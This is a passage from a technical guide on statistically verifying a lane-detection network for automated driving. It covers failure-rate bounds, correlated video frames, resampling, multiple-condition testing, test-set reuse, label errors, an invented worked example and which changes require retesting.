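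A developer can argue for such a rate only from evidence about the system's parts. Suppose dangerous lane errors occur once in 1,000 hours, a monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, and a lane map fails to correct one in 1,000 of those. The combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, but a few thousand hours of driving and a few thousand injected errors are enough to test each factor. In Werling and colleagues' example with three sensors and a vote, 1,000 encounters replace the roughly 100,000 needed to test the combined system. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the developer tests the map on errors that the monitor missed, or shows that the two fail independently.

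Road tests can show that a network meets a Level 2 target, but they take more driving than a simple estimate suggests. Werling and colleagues observe no lane-keeping failures in 2,000 hours and estimate the failure rate at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, an average over the rates that could have produced this result. The 95% upper bound from the same data is 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, so showing a rate below one failure per 2,000 hours at that confidence takes about 6,000 hours without a failure.

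### Why video frames count for less

All these numbers assume independent images, but failures in video often persist from one frame to the next. If n frames come from clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same clip, the effective number of independent frames is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 10,000 frames in clips of 100, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames in the same clip, the effective sample size is 10,000/90.1, or about 111. If no frame fails, the developer can claim a failure rate below 2.7%. Counting all 10,000 frames as independent would lower that limit to 0.03%.

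Labelling more frames from the same clip adds little evidence for the single-image requirement. At this correlation, 100 frames from one clip count as only 1.11 independent frames, so it is better to label one frame from each of many places. Checking the limit on consecutive failures still requires whole clips.

To estimate ρ, the developer first divides the variance in failure rate between clips by the variance expected by chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this ratio, the design effect, for repeated judgements by language models. Suppose half the frames fail in one clip out of every hundred and none fail in the rest, so that 0.5% of all frames fail. The variance between clips is then about 50 times what is expected by chance, which gives a ρ of 0.49 and leaves about 200 effective frames out of 10,000.

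This method does not work when the test finds no failures, because there is then no data on how failures cluster. The cautious solution is to count clips instead of frames. If 598 independent clips of equal length contain no failing frame, fewer than 0.5% of clips contain a failure, and the share of failing frames cannot be higher than that.

Correlation between neighbouring frames has a similar effect within one long recording. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on measuring a vehicle's own motion, gives an example with 1,000 laser scans and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours. The correct confidence interval for the average is ±0.83 centimetres, 13 times wider than the ±0.06 that independent scans would give. The 1,000 scans therefore estimate the average about as precisely as six independent scans would.

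### Resampling by clip or by drive

When a test contains failures, the developer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test data. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 test frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. It draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all frames of each scene and recalculates the score. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. To compare two networks, it scores both on the same draws and calculates the interval for the difference.

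The resampling unit must be large enough to keep related clips together. Clips from one drive share the camera, the sun and often the road surface, so the drive may be a better unit than the clip. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving metrics, resamples both scenes and whole driving logs. When logs were resampled, the intervals for four changes in driving behaviour included zero, so the data did not clearly support those changes. A lane-detection developer should calculate one interval by resampling clips and another by resampling drives, then use the wider one.

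Resampling works badly close to 100%. If no clip contains a failure, no resample does either, and the interval shrinks to a point. Anglin suggests adding one or two artificial successes and the same number of artificial failures before resampling, which improved the intervals in the simulations. When there are few failures, counting whole clips or drives and using the exact bound is simpler and easier for an assessor to check.

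### When every condition must pass

Robustness requirements apply to each condition separately, which makes it harder for a good network to pass. A network with a 90% chance of passing each of 15 conditions has only a 21% chance of passing them all. The developer should therefore plan larger samples for each condition, so that a good network rarely fails by chance.

The confidence level for each condition can stay at 95%. A network that is inadequate in even one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

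This changes if the developer may drop the conditions that fail and keep the rest. If the network is just inadequate in 20 conditions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of conditions tested. For 15 conditions, this raises the minimum from 598 images per condition to 1,138. *When the Score Becomes the Target* uses Holm's method, which is less strict because it relaxes the level after each success. The paper also counts tests left out of its final tables, just as a developer must count dropped conditions.

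### How a verdict is spoiled

When a team repeatedly tests a network on the same test set, studies its failures and retrains it, the network is gradually fitted to those images. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that, in principle, relatively few such rounds can cause substantial overfitting.

The practical evidence is less worrying. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports on new test sets that researchers made for two heavily used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse, and the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. But accuracy generally dropped on the new images, so a network that met a fixed limit on the old images may fail it on new ones, even if it keeps its rank among other networks.

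The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for development after its round. Even with new images, each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) divides one error budget among any number of attempts. Under its formula, a total budget of 5% gives the first three attempts about 2.5%, 0.65% and 0.31%. Without failures, these attempts would need 739, 1,004 and 1,154 new images.

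*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both training and test data. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. People outside the development team should create the final test set, as in the BSI example, and Werling and colleagues advise restricting developers' access to it. Paterson and colleagues would use it only after the team considers the network fit for release.

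They also want the verification set to contain a larger share of difficult images than normal driving does. The overall pass rate then no longer estimates the rate on the road. Suppose low sun makes up 20% of the test set but 2% of driving, and the network fails in 3% of low-sun images and 0.1% of others. It then fails in 0.68% of test images but only 0.16% of images from the road. Reporting the pass rate for each condition separately avoids this confusion.

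**Label errors inflate the measured failure rate.** For *RipBench*, Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) had two experts independently outline rip currents, which are dangerous seaward flows, in 400 video frames. At least 95% of their matched outlines overlapped by more than 0.5, but only 52% to 68% by more than 0.75. At the stricter threshold, the score mostly measures how much people disagree. Lane paint has clearer edges, but the tolerance is much tighter. Suppose a network's sideways error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and therefore exceeds 0.15 metres in 0.27% of cases. If the labels have an independent error with the same standard deviation, the measured failure rate is 3.4%. Even a label error of 2 centimetres raises it to 0.54%, which is enough to fail a good network.

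Errors that the training and test labels share are more dangerous, because the network learns them and they then count as correct in the test. The developer should have a sample labelled twice and compare some labels with surveyed positions on the road.

If a network reaches 99.4% and the team then lowers the accuracy limit to 99.3%, the test no longer provides evidence about the hazard the limit was based on. The York case study comes close to this because validation results were one reason for relaxing its accuracy limit. A limit may change if the analysis behind it was wrong, but the team should record the reason and test again on new images.

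### A complete example

In this invented example, a team wants to release a lane-detection network for dry motorways in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. Its test plan allows two attempts at each requirement, so each attempt uses 97.5% confidence to keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% per requirement. A requirement passes if the lower confidence bound reaches the limit and fails if the upper bound is below it. Any other result is undecided, and the team may not release the network until it has resolved that result.

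Each test image comes from a different short recording, and the recordings were made on different roads or days. An image passes the first three requirements if the network places both lane markings within 0.15 metres of their labels, up to 40 metres ahead. The team tested eight road and light conditions separately, and the table shows only worn markings, the worst of the eight.

| Requirement | Limit | Failures | Measured | Lower bound | Verdict |
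|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all driving | 99.5% of images | 6 in 3,000 | 99.80% | 99.57% | Pass |
| Accuracy, worn markings | 99.5% of images | 52 in 2,000 | 97.40% | 96.6% | **Fail** |
| Sensor noise at the darkest light in the ODD | 99.5% of images | 2 in 1,000 | 99.80% | 99.28% | **Undecided** |
| Augmentation: camera turned by 1°, markings move as expected within 0.05 m | 99.5% of images | 1 in 1,500 | 99.93% | 99.63% | Pass |
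| Attack: no wheel touches a marking within 2.5 s, with the car's lane map active | 95% of scenes | 0 in 72 | 100% | 95.01% | Pass |
| Reproducibility: car's version within 0.02 m of the training version | Every image | 0 in 3,000 | – | – | Pass |

The reproducibility check has no confidence bound because it covers only the listed images. The team tests the limit on long failures separately, on the whole component with its monitor. Showing with 97.5% confidence that the component meets this limit takes about 7,400 hours without a long failure.

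The accuracy and noise tests have the same measured score, 99.80%, but different verdicts, because the team had raw recordings for only 1,000 noise images. More data can settle this, so the second attempt will use 4,000 new images and allow at most 11 failures. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the network has an 89% chance of passing. The team must not keep adding new images to the old ones until the bound clears the limit, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck.

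More test data will not make the network pass on worn markings, because even the upper bound there, 98.1%, is below the requirement. The team has three other options.

**Retraining** addresses the cause of the failures. Ten networks that differ only in random seed scored between 96.1% and 98.9% on worn markings in the development images, so choosing another seed would not be enough. The team needs more training images of worn paint. It can use the 52 failures to decide which images to collect, but the test images then become development data. The team then needs to repeat all the tests on the retrained network with new images.

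**A narrower ODD** would exclude roads with worn markings. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) found that faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were among the dominant causes of failure in cars already on sale. Because the team would be dropping a condition after seeing its result, the other seven must pass at the stricter significance level of 2.5%/8, or 0.31%. They still pass, because each had at most two failures in 2,000 images, and a network with a true failure rate of 0.5% would do that well only 0.27% of the time. ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, requires the team to report such a restriction to the developers of the surrounding system. Those developers must then make the car recognise worn markings, or keep the function off on roads that a current map lists as worn.

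**A runtime monitor** would check the detected markings while the car drives and report when they look wrong. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls such monitors a promising way to improve the safety of systems that rely on learned perception. Here the monitor would have to catch at least 49 of the 52 failures, because four undetected failures in 2,000 images would put the bound on the failure rate at 0.51%, which is too high. The team would have to confirm this on new images and limit false alarms, which needlessly hand control back to the driver.

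The network therefore does not pass for the ODD the team wanted. The quickest sound route is to use a map to exclude worn markings from the ODD, add the monitor as a second safeguard, and repeat the noise test. Retraining can follow in the next version. The restricted release still has to wait until the network passes the noise test and the new safeguards pass theirs.

### Which changes require a new test

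Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. They warn that an outside supplier's model updates, which the system owner does not control, can undermine it. A car maker that buys its network should therefore require the supplier to report every change, however small.

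| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining or fine-tuning | All tests, on new images |
| New processor, conversion or software library | Comparison with the training version, then accuracy on the car's processor |
| New camera, lens, mounting position or image processing | Accuracy, noise and augmentation, with recordings from the new set-up |
| New confidence threshold | All accuracy and robustness tests, and the closed-loop tests |
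| New tracker, controller or lane map | Closed-loop tests, including attacks |
| Wider ODD, such as another country or rain | Every requirement in the added conditions |
| Stronger published attack | Attack test |
| Errors found in the test labels | Rescoring of all results, including passes |

Images can also drift away from the test data while the network stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors, the seasons and new kinds of road user among the causes. For lane detection, a new colour for temporary markings would be enough to cause such drift.

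Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses emergency manoeuvres across BMW's fleet around the clock and can shut the function down in a region where incidents cluster. A maker of lane centring can decide in advance how many failures will trigger an investigation. If 10,000 cars each use the function for an hour a day, a limit of one long failure per 2,000 hours allows an average of five a day. At that rate, twelve or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 180 days, so the maker should investigate if it sees that many. If the failures share a cause, it should test the network again under the condition that caused them.
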